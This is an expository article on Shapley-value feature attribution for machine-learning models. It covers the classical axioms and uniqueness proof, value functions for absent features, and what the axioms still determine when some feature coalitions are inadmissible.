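# Shapley Values for Model Explanation When Some Feature Subsets Must Be Excluded

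## Coalitions, the Shapley value and its use on model features

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing what a group earns among its members. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s for cooperative games, in which players can make binding agreements, and economists have since applied it to shared costs, profits and voting power. Machine-learning researchers use the same rule to explain predictions. Suppose a model predicts a 30 percent risk that an applicant will default on a loan, while its average prediction is 12 percent. The Shapley value splits the 18-point gap among the applicant's features. It might assign 11 points to a low income, 9 to earlier missed payments and minus 2 to age.

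Much of the Shapley value's appeal rests on a theorem that it is the only way of dividing the total that satisfies four plausible conditions. But the theorem assumes that every subset of players can form a group with a definite payoff, and input features often violate this assumption. The week of a pregnancy means little without the feature that records whether the person is pregnant, and a researcher who wants a payoff for "age six, everything else unknown" may end up running the model on a six-year-old with twenty years of work experience. How much the theorem still guarantees in such cases depends on exactly what its proof uses.

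### Games, coalitions and worths

A cooperative game consists of a finite set N of n players and a function v that assigns a number v(S) to every subset S of N, with v(∅) = 0. Each subset S is called a coalition, N is the grand coalition, and v(S) is the worth of S. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explained the worth as the amount a coalition can be sure of winning whatever the other players do. Writing the worth as a single number also assumes that the members measure their gains on one scale and can transfer them freely to each other, as they could with money.

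In a small game from Airiau's lecture slides *Cooperative Games*, three players each earn nothing alone. Players 1 and 2 together earn 90, players 1 and 3 earn 80, players 2 and 3 earn 70, and all three together earn 120. The problem is how to split the 120 among them.

The term "coalition structure" can mislead because in game theory it often means a partition of the players into separate teams. Acharya and de Raaij (2026) use it this way in *Feature Attribution*, a set of Harvard lecture notes. For example, putting players 1 and 2 in one team and player 3 in another would give a coalition structure of the game above, but every subset would still have its worth. The problem for features is instead which subsets may form at all. A coalition is admissible if it may form and has a defined worth, and the admissible family is the set of all admissible coalitions. In the classical theory, this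 family contains all 2ⁿ subsets.

### The formula, worked two ways

Let the players enter a room one at a time, and credit each with the change in worth that their arrival brings. This change, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), is the marginal contribution of player i to the coalition S already in the room. It depends on who came earlier, so the Shapley value averages it over all n! orders of arrival:

φᵢ(v) = (1/n!) · Σ over all orders π of [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

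Here P is the set of players who come before i in the order π. Three players have six orders:

| Order of arrival | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 90 | 0 | 30 | 120 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 50 | 0 | 70 | 120 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 120 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 50 | 70 | 0 | 120 |
| Average | 45 | 40 | 35 | 120 |

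Each row adds up to 120 because the intermediate worths cancel and leave v(N) − v(∅). The averages therefore also add up to 120.

Many orders repeat the same calculation. Player 1 contributes 50 both when 2 and 3 arrive in that order and when they arrive in reverse. Grouping the orders by the set S that precedes player i gives the subset form:

φᵢ(v) = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

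The members of S can arrive in |S|! ways and the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways, so the weight is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three players the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when it has one member and 1/3 when it has two. For player 1 the sum is

(1/3)·0 + (1/6)·90 + (1/6)·80 + (1/3)·(120 − 70) = 0 + 15 + 13⅓ + 16⅔ = 45,

which agrees with the table. The weights can look arbitrary next to a plain average over subsets. Acharya and de Raaij give the reason for them: averaging over orders makes every size of S, from 0 to n − 1, equally likely. A plain average over subsets would put nearly all its weight on coalitions of about half the players.

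Shapley's glove market shows how the Shapley value treats interchangeable players. Two traders each hold a right glove, a third holds a left glove, and a matched pair sells for $1. A right-glove holder adds value only when they join after the left-glove holder and before the other right-glove holder, which happens in one of the six possible orders. In Shapley's table, the left-glove holder therefore gets 0.667 and the right-glove holders get 0.167 each, although they would get nothing in a competitive market.

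Hellman and Peretz (2018), in *Values for cooperative games over graphs and games with inadmissible coalitions*, list three of the assumptions behind the story of the room: every subset can form, players join but never leave, and they join one at a time. The subset form also makes the first assumption, since it contains the worth of every coalition. A player's share depends even on the worth of coalitions that exclude that player. If players 2 and 3 could earn 100 together instead of 70, player 1's share would drop from 45 to 35, and the other two would gain 5 each. Without a number for v({2, 3}), no one's share can be calculated from the formula. Dubey (2024), in *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value*, accordingly notes that the Shapley value is undefined when coalitions are missing.

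### Four axioms and one rule

The stronger argument for the Shapley value starts from conditions that a fair division should meet, since averaging over orders is only one of many reasonable ideas. Here φᵢ(v) denotes the share that a rule φ gives to player i in the game v.

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then i and j get equal shares.
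- Null player: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, so that the arrival of i never changes a worth, then i gets 0.
- Additivity: if a game v + w gives each coalition the sum of its worths in v and in w, then each player's share in v + w is the sum of that player's shares in v and in w.

Authors group these conditions differently. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry credits Shapley with three axioms, the first of which combines efficiency with the null player condition. Its version of symmetry requires that relabelling the players only relabels the shares. These differences don't change the theorem when the full set of coalitions is used.

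The other three conditions appeal to ordinary ideas of fairness, while additivity compares games that may be unrelated. In his slides, Airiau finds additivity natural for cost sharing, where the cost of a joint service is the sum of the costs of its parts, and for payoffs that players interpret as expected values. He also notes the objection that the combined game may induce behaviour that neither of its parts would. Additivity is useful for explaining predictions when a model's output is the sum of the outputs of many decision trees. If the worths add up in the same way, an analyst can explain each tree separately and add the results.

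By the theorem, exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms. The proof breaks a game into pieces simple enough that the axioms determine each player's share in every piece.

The pieces are unanimity games. For a nonempty set T of players, the unanimity game u_T assigns a worth of 1 to every coalition that contains all of T and 0 to every other coalition. The axioms fix how the game c·u_T is divided, for any number c. A player outside T never changes a coalition's worth by joining it, so that player gets 0 by the null player axiom. The members of T are interchangeable, so they get equal shares by symmetry. By efficiency the shares add up to c, so each member of T must get c/|T|.

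Next, every game is a sum of scaled unanimity games, in exactly one way. The scaling factors are the dividends of the game. The dividend d(T) is the part of the worth of T that its smaller coalitions do not already account for:

d(T) = v(T) − Σ of d(R) over all nonempty R strictly inside T

One computes the dividends starting with the smallest coalitions. In the three-player example, the single players have dividend 0 and the pairs have dividends 90, 80 and 70, which add up to 240. The grand coalition earns only 120, so the dividend of {1, 2, 3} is 120 − 240 = −120, which shows that a dividend can be negative even when no worth is.

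There is only one such decomposition because the unanimity games are linearly independent. Suppose some combination of them, with coefficients not all zero, gave every coalition a worth of 0. Choose a smallest set T₀ whose coefficient is not zero. Only unanimity games for subsets of T₀ give T₀ a nonzero worth, and all of those except u_T₀ have coefficient 0. The worth of T₀ is therefore the coefficient of u_T₀, which is not zero, contradicting the assumption. There are 2ⁿ − 1 unanimity games and a game has 2ⁿ − 1 free worths, so every game is a combination of unanimity games.

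By additivity, player i's share must be the sum of d(T)/|T| over all sets T that contain i. For player 1 that is 90/2 + 80/2 − 120/3 = 45, which matches the two earlier calculations. The average over orders of arrival has all four properties, so a rule that satisfies them exists.

The proof uses a unanimity game for every nonempty subset of the players, which means 7 games for three players and 1,048,575 for 20. Each game's coefficient, called its dividend, depends on the worth of its own set and of every set inside it. If some coalitions have undefined worth, the available games and the formula for their coefficients both change, and uniqueness can fail.

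Other derivations of the same rule have the same requirement. One objection to the axioms is that they cover games nobody is playing. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that it is enough to impose them on the games built by adding and subtracting subgames of the single game v. But a subgame restricts v to a subset of the players, and there is one for each subset. Dubey uses no axioms on games, and instead supposes that each player has to use certain facilities, each with a fixed cost however many people use it. A coalition's worth is the total cost of the facilities its members use. The obvious arrangement is to split each facility's cost equally among its users. Dubey put the problem to high-school students, actors, politicians and others who knew no game theory, and they all proposed this split. Every game can be represented this way, and the equal split always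 gives the Shapley value. But a general game may need a separate facility for every nonempty set of users, or 2ⁿ − 1 facilities in all.

### From a model to a game

Dubey recalls that Shapley stated an axiom in a 1951 working paper, no longer commonly mentioned, that the value of a game depends only on the worths of its coalitions. The axiom now seems trivial to most game theorists because they define a game by its worths. It matters for a prediction model because the formula uses only the numbers v(S), regardless of how they were obtained.

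A model f takes a complete list of feature values and returns a number, so it gives no value for a coalition such as "income and age only". As Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) write in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, machine learning models "are not coalitional games by default". To make a game out of f and one explained input x, the researcher treats the features as players and a coalition S as the set of features that are present. A present feature keeps its value from x. An absent feature has no such obvious value, so the researcher has to decide what absence means.

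Training a new model on each subset of features would avoid the decision. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) describes a feature selection game that does this, using the retrained model's accuracy as the worth of each subset. This game measures how useful the features are for learning a task, but it does not explain how a particular trained model arrived at a particular prediction.

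For that purpose researchers keep f fixed and fill in the absent features. A rule that turns a model and an input into a worth for each coalition is a value function. (Game theorists sometimes give this name to the division rule φ instead.) The simplest one replaces every absent feature with a fixed baseline value, such as zero or the average. The two most common ones average over the data. Let X be a random input from the data distribution, and let x_S and X_S stand for the parts of x and X that belong to the features in S. The marginal value function is

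v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_{N∖S}) ],

and the conditional value function is

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

The marginal value function draws the absent features from the data without regard to the present ones, while the conditional value function draws them from their distribution given the present ones. "Marginal" here refers to the marginal distribution of the absent features, not to marginal contributions. Some authors call the marginal value function interventional or off-manifold and the conditional one observational or on-manifold.

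Acharya and de Raaij illustrate the marginal and conditional value functions with a table of five data rows. The explained input x is (3, 8, 2, 5), and its first two features are present. Only two of the rows also begin with 3 and 8. The marginal value function replaces the first two entries of every row with 3 and 8, then averages the model's five outputs. The row (4, 7, 5, 5), for example, becomes (3, 8, 5, 5), which is not in the table. An input that takes some values from x and the rest from elsewhere is called a hybrid input. The conditional value function averages the model's outputs on only the two rows that already begin with 3 and 8.

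When the features are statistically independent, the two formulas give the same worths. Otherwise they generally define different games and lead to different attributions, where an attribution is the share of the prediction credited to one feature. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider the value function often the most consequential modelling choice in the procedure. Researchers still disagree about which one to use.

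Both value functions give the empty coalition the model's average prediction E[f(X)], which is rarely 0. This breaks the convention v(∅) = 0, but it matters little because the Shapley formula contains only differences between worths. The attributions then add up to v(N) − v(∅), the gap between the prediction for x and the average prediction. The other axioms also hold as statements about v. A feature is a null player if adding it never changes a coalition's worth, which is not the same as the model never using it.

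Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko brought this construction into machine learning around 2010 with IME, a method that estimated the shares by sampling combinations of features. It became widely known through SHAP (short for Shapley additive explanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee presented in 2017. They considered explanations that assign each feature a number, with the numbers adding up to the prediction, and argued that among these only the Shapley value satisfies a short list of desirable properties. According to Chen and colleagues, Lundberg and Lee first defined the worth of a coalition as the conditional expectation, then suggested the marginal expectation as a practical substitute because the conditional one is hard to compute. Both value functions have therefore been called SHAP from the beginning, and the uniqueness argument applies only after one of them has been chosen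 to define the game.

Later work has mostly tried to speed up the calculation, since an exact one needs a number of worths that grows exponentially with the number of features. Chen and colleagues count 24 distinct algorithms. A common approach draws orders of arrival at random and averages the marginal contributions along them. Rozemberczki and colleagues trace this approach to 2009 work on general cooperative games. Sampling reduces the number of worths to evaluate, but any coalition may appear in a random order, so every coalition must still have a worth.

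## What it means for a feature subset to be excluded

Researchers exclude coalitions of features from the calculation for several reasons. A coalition may have no meaning by itself. It may be meaningful, but the hybrid input built from it may describe something that cannot exist. The input may be possible but too rare for anyone to estimate the coalition's worth from the data. Or the coalition may just have a low worth, in which case no value is missing. People often confuse these cases, but they need different remedies, and not all of them conflict with the uniqueness theorem.

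### Subsets with no meaning of their own

Many models cannot take a category such as colour as input, so analysts replace it with a set of yes-or-no columns, known as a one-hot code. If an item can be red, green or blue, it gets three columns, and exactly one of them contains a 1. If each column counts as a player, a coalition can contain the "green" column without the "red" one. The worth of a coalition with only some of the colour columns is of no use to someone who wants to know how much colour mattered to a prediction.

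Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, note that coding a categorical feature as several columns changes the number of players, which affects the attributions of all the features. Analysts commonly add up the columns' attributions to get one for the category, a practice that *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls a common misconception. Amoukou and colleagues measured the error for a model with one three-valued category and three numerical features. For the input they plotted, attributions changed sign with the choice of code and often had the opposite sign to those computed with the category as a single player. The differences could be very large for almost all of 1,000 further inputs.

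For example, suppose a model outputs 1 for large green items and 0 for everything else. The explained item is large and green, and absent features take their values from a small red item. With size and colour as the players, neither raises the output alone and together they raise it by 1, so each gets 1/2. Now replace colour with a "red" and a "green" column, where a blue item has 0 in both. When only size and "green" are present, the hybrid input is a large item marked both red and green, for which the original model has no output. Amoukou and colleagues extend the model by setting its output to 0 on such inputs. (Their own worths are conditional and never use these outputs, but the worths in this example do.) Only the full coalition then raises the output, so each of the three players gets 1/3. Size's share has dropped from 1/2 to 1/3, although the model's output is the same for every real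 item. If the coded model instead checked only the "green" column, it would return 1 for the red-and-green item, and size would get 1/2 again.

Interaction terms, which are columns that multiply two others, such as x₁x₂, raise a similar problem. Under John Nelder's marginality principle, explained in *A Note on High Dimensional Linear Regression with Interactions* (2014), a regression should include an interaction only if it also includes the variables it is made from. Otherwise the model depends on where each variable's scale has its zero. Adding a constant c to x₁ turns the product into x₁x₂ + c·x₂, so a change from Celsius to kelvin would introduce an effect of x₂ that the model had left out. But the principle is a guide to choosing models, and if the data follow an equation such as Y = 1 + 2X₁X₂ plus noise, the interaction is meaningful without separate terms for X₁ and X₂.

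Huettner and Sunder (2012), in *Axiomatic arguments for decomposing goodness of fit*, exclude some coalitions when they divide a regression's goodness of fit among its variables. They group the dummies for one categorical variable, or the powers of one variable, and drop every sub-model that contains only part of each of two or more groups. For four variables in two pairs, this leaves 8 of the 24 orders in which the variables can enter the model. One group at a time can still be split. In their regression of German men's wages, for example, years of schooling, a cognitive test score and the product of the two form one group, and the product can enter before either factor.

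Whether a feature makes sense alone sometimes depends on its value. In *Variable importance without impossible data*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023) imagine one column for whether a person has children and another for whether the first child is male. A 1 in the second column implies that the person has a child, but a 0 could mean that the first child is a daughter or that the person has no children, and the first column is needed to tell which.

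A coalition called meaningless can still have a worth that is computable. "Not green" picks out a definite set of items, and a computer can average the model's predictions over them. Calling the coalition meaningless is a judgment that its worth should not be used to answer the question asked.

### Impossible hybrid inputs

Other coalitions are perfectly meaningful, and the trouble starts when the analyst fills in the absent features. In the census data that Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, analysed, the present features might include "never married" while the fill-in supplies "husband" for the person's relationship in the household. Mase and colleagues list others:

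- people who graduated from high school before they were born
- people who live in both Idaho and Los Angeles County
- patients whose systolic blood pressure, the peak of each heartbeat, is below their diastolic pressure, the trough
- patients whose minimum oxygen saturation is above their average

In an earlier paper, *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021) called the blood pressure case physically impossible and the graduation case logically impossible. The model has no training data for either.

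Every item on the list mixes the records of at least two people. No single person's record could produce one, because if an input x can occur, so can every subset of its values. Suppose first that the features take finitely many values, so that x can occur when P(X = x) > 0. Whenever a random input X equals x in full, it also agrees with x on the features in S. Therefore

P(X_S = x_S) ≥ P(X = x) > 0

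for every coalition S. With continuous features a single point usually has probability 0, and x belongs to the support if every neighbourhood of x has positive probability. Any neighbourhood of x_S becomes a neighbourhood of x once the other features may take any value, so it has positive probability too. The argument fails only if x itself cannot occur, for example because someone typed it in wrongly.

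An impossible input therefore results from how the absent features are filled in, not from the coalition. Mase and colleagues' 2023 paper includes a toy dataset with three binary features in which every combination except (1, 1, 0) can occur. Suppose the explained input is (1, 1, 1) and its first two features are present. Their values can occur together, since the explained input has them. With this same coalition, taking the third value from a row that ends in 1 gives the hybrid input (1, 1, 1), while taking it from a row that ends in 0 gives the impossible (1, 1, 0). An analyst who objects to the second hybrid can keep the coalition and fill in the absent feature differently, as Frye and colleagues do with the conditional value function.

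Many hybrids are improbable but not impossible. Mase and colleagues mention a defendant with the lowest age and the most prior arrests in the data, and a Boston district with both many large lots and high crime. They note that algorithms can flag unusual inputs, but that nobody can reliably say exactly where the support of a distribution ends. A definition or a law of nature can rule out particular combinations. Whether any other hybrid counts as impossible depends on a threshold that someone has to choose.

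### Subsets too rare to measure

The inequality above guarantees that x_S has positive probability, but that probability may be tiny. The conditional value function is the average prediction among inputs that match x on S, and a dataset may contain very few of them. Amoukou and colleagues work with decision trees, which sort inputs into final groups called leaves. When all features are categorical, they estimate the probability of a leaf as the fraction of rows matching x on S that fall into it. This estimate is unreliable if, for example, only three rows match.

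Rows rarely match exactly on continuous features, so Amoukou and colleagues sort each feature's values into ten bins of equal size. Even with binning, each feature added to S would cut the number of matching rows tenfold if the features were independent. Out of 100,000 rows, about ten would match on four features and about one on five. Correlated features slow the decline, but Frye and colleagues still consider this kind of direct estimate unusable for high-dimensional data.

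Averaging over matching subjects can work well when there are few features and the categories are coarse. Mase and colleagues (2021) studied 5,278 criminal defendants using age, race, gender, number of prior convictions and whether the charge was a felony. Their categories allow at most 120 combinations, an average of 44 defendants each. They define the worth of S as the average prediction among the subjects who match the explained subject on S. This group is never empty because it always contains the explained subject. With many features, though, that subject is often the only one left. The estimated worth then equals the prediction for that subject, and every feature added later gets a marginal contribution of 0, however much it would matter in a larger sample.

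A rare coalition still has a true worth, and more data would bring the estimate closer to it, whereas no amount of data would include a never-married husband. Leaving out a rare coalition because its estimate is too noisy doesn't make it inadmissible in the sense of the theory.

### A low worth is not an exclusion

Dubey describes a retailer who receives goods from several producers and sells them in bundles. An international retailer would not put left-hand-drive and right-hand-drive cars in one bundle for a single country, and would not sell such a bundle just to measure the loss. Dubey therefore treats the bundle as infeasible instead of inventing a negative worth for it.

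An invented number would affect everyone's share. Suppose that in the three-player game from Airiau's slides, the pair {2, 3} is an absurd bundle that nobody has ever sold, and that the analyst fills the gap with a guess:

| Worth entered for {2, 3} | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (the original game) | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| 0 | 68⅓ | 28⅓ | 23⅓ |
| −100 | 101⅔ | 11⅔ | 6⅔ |

Using zero is not neutral, because it moves more than 23 units to player 1. If the retailer had actually sold the bundle and lost 100, the last row would be the correct division, because the bundle would then have a worth of −100, and whether a worth exists doesn't depend on its size.

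The same goes for features. Suppose that knowing only an applicant's age barely changes the average prediction. The coalition {age} then has a worth close to that of the empty coalition. Dropping it would discard a measurement that the calculation needs to show that age has little effect alone.

In economic games, it is not always clear whether to exclude a coalition or give it a lower worth. Hellman and Peretz suggest that players may have to pay to form a coalition, and that the coalition should count as inadmissible if the price is prohibitive. A modeller could instead keep the coalition and subtract the price from its worth. This does not work for Hellman and Peretz's other reasons for exclusion, such as social taboos and missing links in a network, because the coalition then has no worth to subtract from.

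### The argument in premises

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue that all coalitions are acceptable in game theory but that some sets of features should not count in explanation. The argument at issue here is narrower and concerns only the uniqueness theorem:

1. The four axioms single out one division rule when every coalition is admissible and has a defined worth.
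2. When the players are features, some coalitions are not admissible.
3. Therefore nobody can cite the uniqueness theorem, as it stands, to justify Shapley attributions.

The first premise is a proved theorem, so an opponent can only argue that it is irrelevant. That would take a second theorem showing that the same axioms still determine a unique rule for the particular family of admissible subsets. Hellman and Peretz found that this holds for only some families, so a defender of Shapley attributions has to say which family applies.

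The second premise is easier to challenge, and its strength depends on the kind of exclusion. It is strongest for coalitions that contain only part of a one-hot code, because the objection there is to the coalition itself. Even then, the premise fails if an analyst treats the whole category as one player, because those coalitions no longer exist. An analyst can also deny that an excluded coalition is meaningless, for example when an interaction does act alone. Rare coalitions do not support the premise, because their worths are only hard to estimate, and neither do coalitions with low worths.

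The coalition behind each impossible hybrid is itself possible, so these hybrids establish the second premise only if a number computed from an impossible input does not count as a worth. Mase and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that users cannot trust explanations that rely on such values. One reply is that a model returns an output for any input, so every coalition has a worth. Another is to switch to the conditional value function, which by the inequality above always has possible inputs to average over.

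Marques-Silva and Huang's example contains none of the four kinds of exclusion. Their decision tree has four binary features, and all 16 inputs are possible and equally likely. The explained input has four zeros and the prediction 0. Fixing features 2, 3 and 4 at 0 guarantees that prediction, and no other minimal set of features does, so they call feature 1 irrelevant to the prediction. Yet feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0.172, while the other three features get −0.120 each. Every coalition is meaningful and possible, and anyone can calculate its worth exactly, so the uniqueness theorem applies in full. They object that some of these worths should not affect a feature's importance.

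Some methods use only minimal sets of features that guarantee a prediction. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) rejects the Shapley value for combining these sets because its formula also needs the worths of other sets. But these methods exclude the other sets because of the type of explanation someone wants, and the excluded sets still have worths.

Marques-Silva and Huang have since changed their explanation of the misleading scores. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva blame the function that SHAP uses to assign worths. *The Explanation Game* (2025) likewise attributes the flaws solely to that function and replaces it with another, which still gives every set of features a worth. This amounts to giving up the second premise for their examples. Létoffé and colleagues accept that the Shapley value is unique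 once the worths are fixed. But two analysts who fill in absent features differently can assign different worths, so both could cite the theorem correctly and still disagree about which feature mattered most.

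## What Shapley's axioms still determine when coalitions are missing

An analyst who drops a coalition can no longer use the Shapley formula, but can still apply the axioms to the remaining worths. Hellman and Peretz do this by defining games only on a fixed family of admissible coalitions, which contains at least ∅ and N, and asking which division rules satisfy Shapley's four axioms.

Efficiency and additivity are unchanged. A player i is now null if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) whenever S and S ∪ {i} are both admissible. Symmetry still requires that relabelling the players relabels their shares in the same way, but only for relabellings that turn admissible coalitions into admissible ones.

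When every subset is admissible, exactly one rule satisfies Shapley's axioms. If some are excluded, there may be none, one or infinitely many. The story of players entering a room rests on three assumptions, and Hellman and Peretz drop only the assumption that every subset can form. Whether any rule satisfies the axioms then depends on how far players can still arrive one at a time without anyone leaving.

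### Families with no rule at all

Suppose there are two players and only ∅ and {1, 2} are admissible. Player 1 could arrive first, forming {1}, or join {2}, but neither {1} nor {2} is admissible. Player 1 therefore has no admissible arrivals, and so none that change a coalition's worth, which makes player 1 null. The same is true of player 2. The null player axiom then gives both players 0, but efficiency requires their shares to add up to v({1, 2}). If v({1, 2}) is 10, no rule can satisfy both axioms.

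Hellman and Peretz prove that a rule exists exactly when the family is connected, meaning that some sequence of admissible coalitions leads from ∅ to N, with one player joining or leaving at each step. A rule needs such a sequence because, without one, a game can assign a worth of 1 to N and to every admissible coalition that can be reached from N by such steps, and 0 to all the others, including ∅. No single arrival changes the worth in this game, so the null-player axiom gives every player 0, but efficiency requires the players' shares to sum to 1.

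This result matters for one-hot codes, which gave the best reason for excluding coalitions. If the features are size, "red" and "green", excluding every coalition with just one colour column leaves ∅, {size}, {red, green} and N. The colour columns can never be added separately, so both are null in every game, and size must receive all of v(N). But in a game where the colour columns produce all the value and size adds nothing, size is null too and must receive zero. No rule can therefore satisfy the axioms when exactly the coalitions that make no sense are excluded.

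A sequence in which players sometimes leave is enough for a rule to exist, but the rule can give a player a negative share even when a larger coalition is never worth less than a smaller one inside it. Hellman and Peretz give an example with five players. Starting from the empty coalition, players 1, 2 and 3 join in turn, player 1 leaves, players 4 and 5 join in turn, and player 1 returns. The only admissible coalitions are those formed along the way, including the empty one. The only rule that satisfies the axioms credits each player with the change in worth at each of their own steps, including steps out. Suppose that {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4}, {2, 3, 4, 5} and N are worth 1 and the other coalitions are worth 0. Player 1 then gets 0 for joining, −1 for leaving and 0 for returning, and the five shares are −1, 0, 1, 1 and 0.

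To rule this out, Hellman and Peretz add a fifth condition, monotonicity, which requires that nobody's share be negative if larger coalitions never earn less than the smaller ones inside them. A rule that also satisfies this condition exists exactly when the players can build N from ∅ by arrivals alone. They can't in the five-player family, but they could if {1, 2, 3, 4} were also admissible.

### Families with too many rules

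Now suppose three features lie on a path 1–2–3, such as readings taken at three successive times, and only unbroken stretches are admissible. This excludes only the coalition {1, 3} and leaves four of the six orders of arrival. Swapping 1 and 3 does not change the family of admissible coalitions, so a symmetric rule must give equal weight to two orders that differ only by that swap. Let 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 have total weight t, and let 2, 1, 3 and 2, 3, 1 have total weight 1 − t.

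Consider the game that pays 1 when players 1 and 2 are both present and 0 otherwise. Whoever completes the pair gets the credit:

| Order of arrival | Weight | Player who gets the 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | t/2 | 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | t/2 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | (1 − t)/2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | (1 − t)/2 | 1 |

The shares are (1 − t/2, t/2, 0), and all four axioms hold for every t. The marginal contributions in each order sum to v(N) and the weights sum to 1, so the rule is efficient. Player 3 is null and gets 0. The rule is additive because it is a weighted sum of marginal contributions, and it is symmetric because mirror-image orders have equal weights.

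Several choices of t look reasonable, and the axioms give no reason to prefer one over the others. If the four orders are equally likely, then t = 1/2, which gives (3/4, 1/4, 0). If each player is equally likely to arrive first, then t = 2/3, which gives (2/3, 1/3, 0). Setting t = 1 splits the payoff equally between players 1 and 2, as the ordinary Shapley value would if {1, 3} were admissible with a worth of 0.

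The four axioms allow negative weights, so they permit absurd-looking choices such as t = 4, which gives (−1, 2, 0). Adding monotonicity restricts t to between 0 and 1, which keeps player 1's share between 1/2 and 1, but still leaves infinitely many rules.

Hellman and Peretz explain this freedom by treating a rule as a flow. A weighted arrow runs from S to S ∪ {i} whenever both are admissible, and player i's share is the weighted sum of the marginal contributions on i's arrows. If scaling a game also scales the shares, the null player and efficiency axioms hold exactly when the weights form a flow, meaning that the total weight entering each coalition between ∅ and N equals the total leaving it, and the total entering N is 1. In the ordinary three-player Shapley value, for instance, the arrow into {1} has weight 1/3 and the two arrows out of it have weight 1/6 each. Symmetry adds only that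 arrows matched by an allowed relabelling have equal weights. On the path, many choices of weights meet all these requirements, one for each t.

Monotonicity requires the weight on every arrow to be non-negative. A flow with non-negative weights is equivalent to a probability distribution over admissible orders, so we can still picture the players entering a room one at a time in random order, though the orders need not be equally likely.

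Adding monotonicity often cannot restore uniqueness. A family is well-connected if every admissible coalition occurs in some admissible order. Hellman and Peretz prove that a well-connected family has a unique rule exactly when every rule satisfying the four axioms is monotonic. In such a family, if monotonicity excludes any rules, more than one remains. The five-player family with {1, 2, 3, 4} added is not well-connected, and monotonicity does single out one rule there. That rule allows only the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, so the worths of {2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4, 5} no longer affect anyone's share.

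### Which families keep a unique rule

The path is one example of a large class of games in which players are the nodes of a graph and a coalition is admissible if its members are connected through one another. Roger Myerson, who introduced such games in 1977, gave a disconnected coalition the total worth of its connected parts, whereas Hellman and Peretz leave its worth undefined. A rule always exists if the whole graph is connected. Grabisch (2013) notes in *The core of games on ordered structures and graphs* that a sequence of connected coalitions from ∅ to N adds one player at a time if no other connected coalition can be inserted into it.

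Uniqueness is much rarer. Hellman and Peretz prove that the monotonic rule is unique only on cycles and on complete graphs, where every pair of players is linked and every coalition is therefore admissible. The same holds without requiring monotonicity, since both kinds of graph are well-connected.

The proof starts with graphs in which no relabelling that preserves the links can move player x to the position of player y. One rule can then use only orders that begin with x or a player interchangeable with x, and another can do the same with y. In a game that pays 1 to every nonempty coalition, the first player to arrive receives the full 1, so the two rules give different payoffs. On the path, x can be an end player and y the middle player.

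Even if all the players are interchangeable, the axioms can allow more than one rule when removing some connected group leaves the remaining players disconnected. For this case, Hellman and Peretz construct two rules that differ in how often a pair of unlinked players arrives last. Only complete graphs and cycles avoid both problems.

Even where the rule is unique, it may not divide a unanimity game equally. On a cycle 1–2–3–4, the coalitions {1, 3} and {2, 4} are missing. Suppose the game is worth 1 when players 1, 2 and 3 are all present, and 0 otherwise. Players 1 and 3 can be together without player 2 only if player 4 is there to link them, so player 2 completes the trio only by joining last. By symmetry, each player is last with probability 1/4, so player 2 gets 1/4. Players 1 and 3 get 3/8 each, whereas the ordinary Shapley value would give all three 1/3.

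Some useful families do not come from a graph. Huettner and Sunder's restriction for two pairs of regression variables allows a coalition to split one pair but not both, which leaves eight orders. Swapping the members of a pair or swapping the two pairs preserves the family. These relabellings can turn any of the eight orders into any other, so a symmetric rule based on orders must weight them equally. Every admissible coalition occurs in one of the orders, and Hellman and Peretz's results imply that the four axioms determine a unique rule.

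The argument fails if one group has three variables and the other has two. No relabelling can exchange the groups, and the axioms do not determine how often each should enter first. The attributions could therefore stop being unique just because one categorical feature has an extra category.

### Where the classical proof breaks

The original proof splits a game into unanimity games, divides the payoff of each among the players, and adds up the results. This decomposition still works when coalitions are missing, with one unanimity game for each nonempty admissible coalition. An analyst can compute each coalition's dividend from the values of the admissible coalitions it contains, including itself.

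Additivity alone permits some rules that treat irrational multiples of a game differently from rational ones. Hellman and Peretz show that these rules do not affect whether a rule exists or whether it is unique, and monotonicity excludes them. The serious problem is dividing each unanimity game among its members.

#### Symmetry applies to fewer players

In the classical proof, all members of a unanimity game's coalition get equal shares because they are interchangeable. On the path, swapping players 1 and 2 turns the admissible coalition {2, 3} into the excluded {1, 3}, so symmetry does not require players 1 and 2 to get equal shares in the game where a coalition is worth 1 if it contains both of them and 0 otherwise. Dubey likewise counts two players as symmetric only if replacing one with the other changes neither a coalition's worth nor whether it is admissible.

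Comparing players only where both worths exist contradicts the other axioms. In the same game, players 1 and 2 each earn 0 alone, and their only other comparison requires the missing worth of {1, 3}, so they would get equal shares. The same is true of players 2 and 3. Player 3 is null and gets 0, so all three would get 0, although they have 1 to divide.

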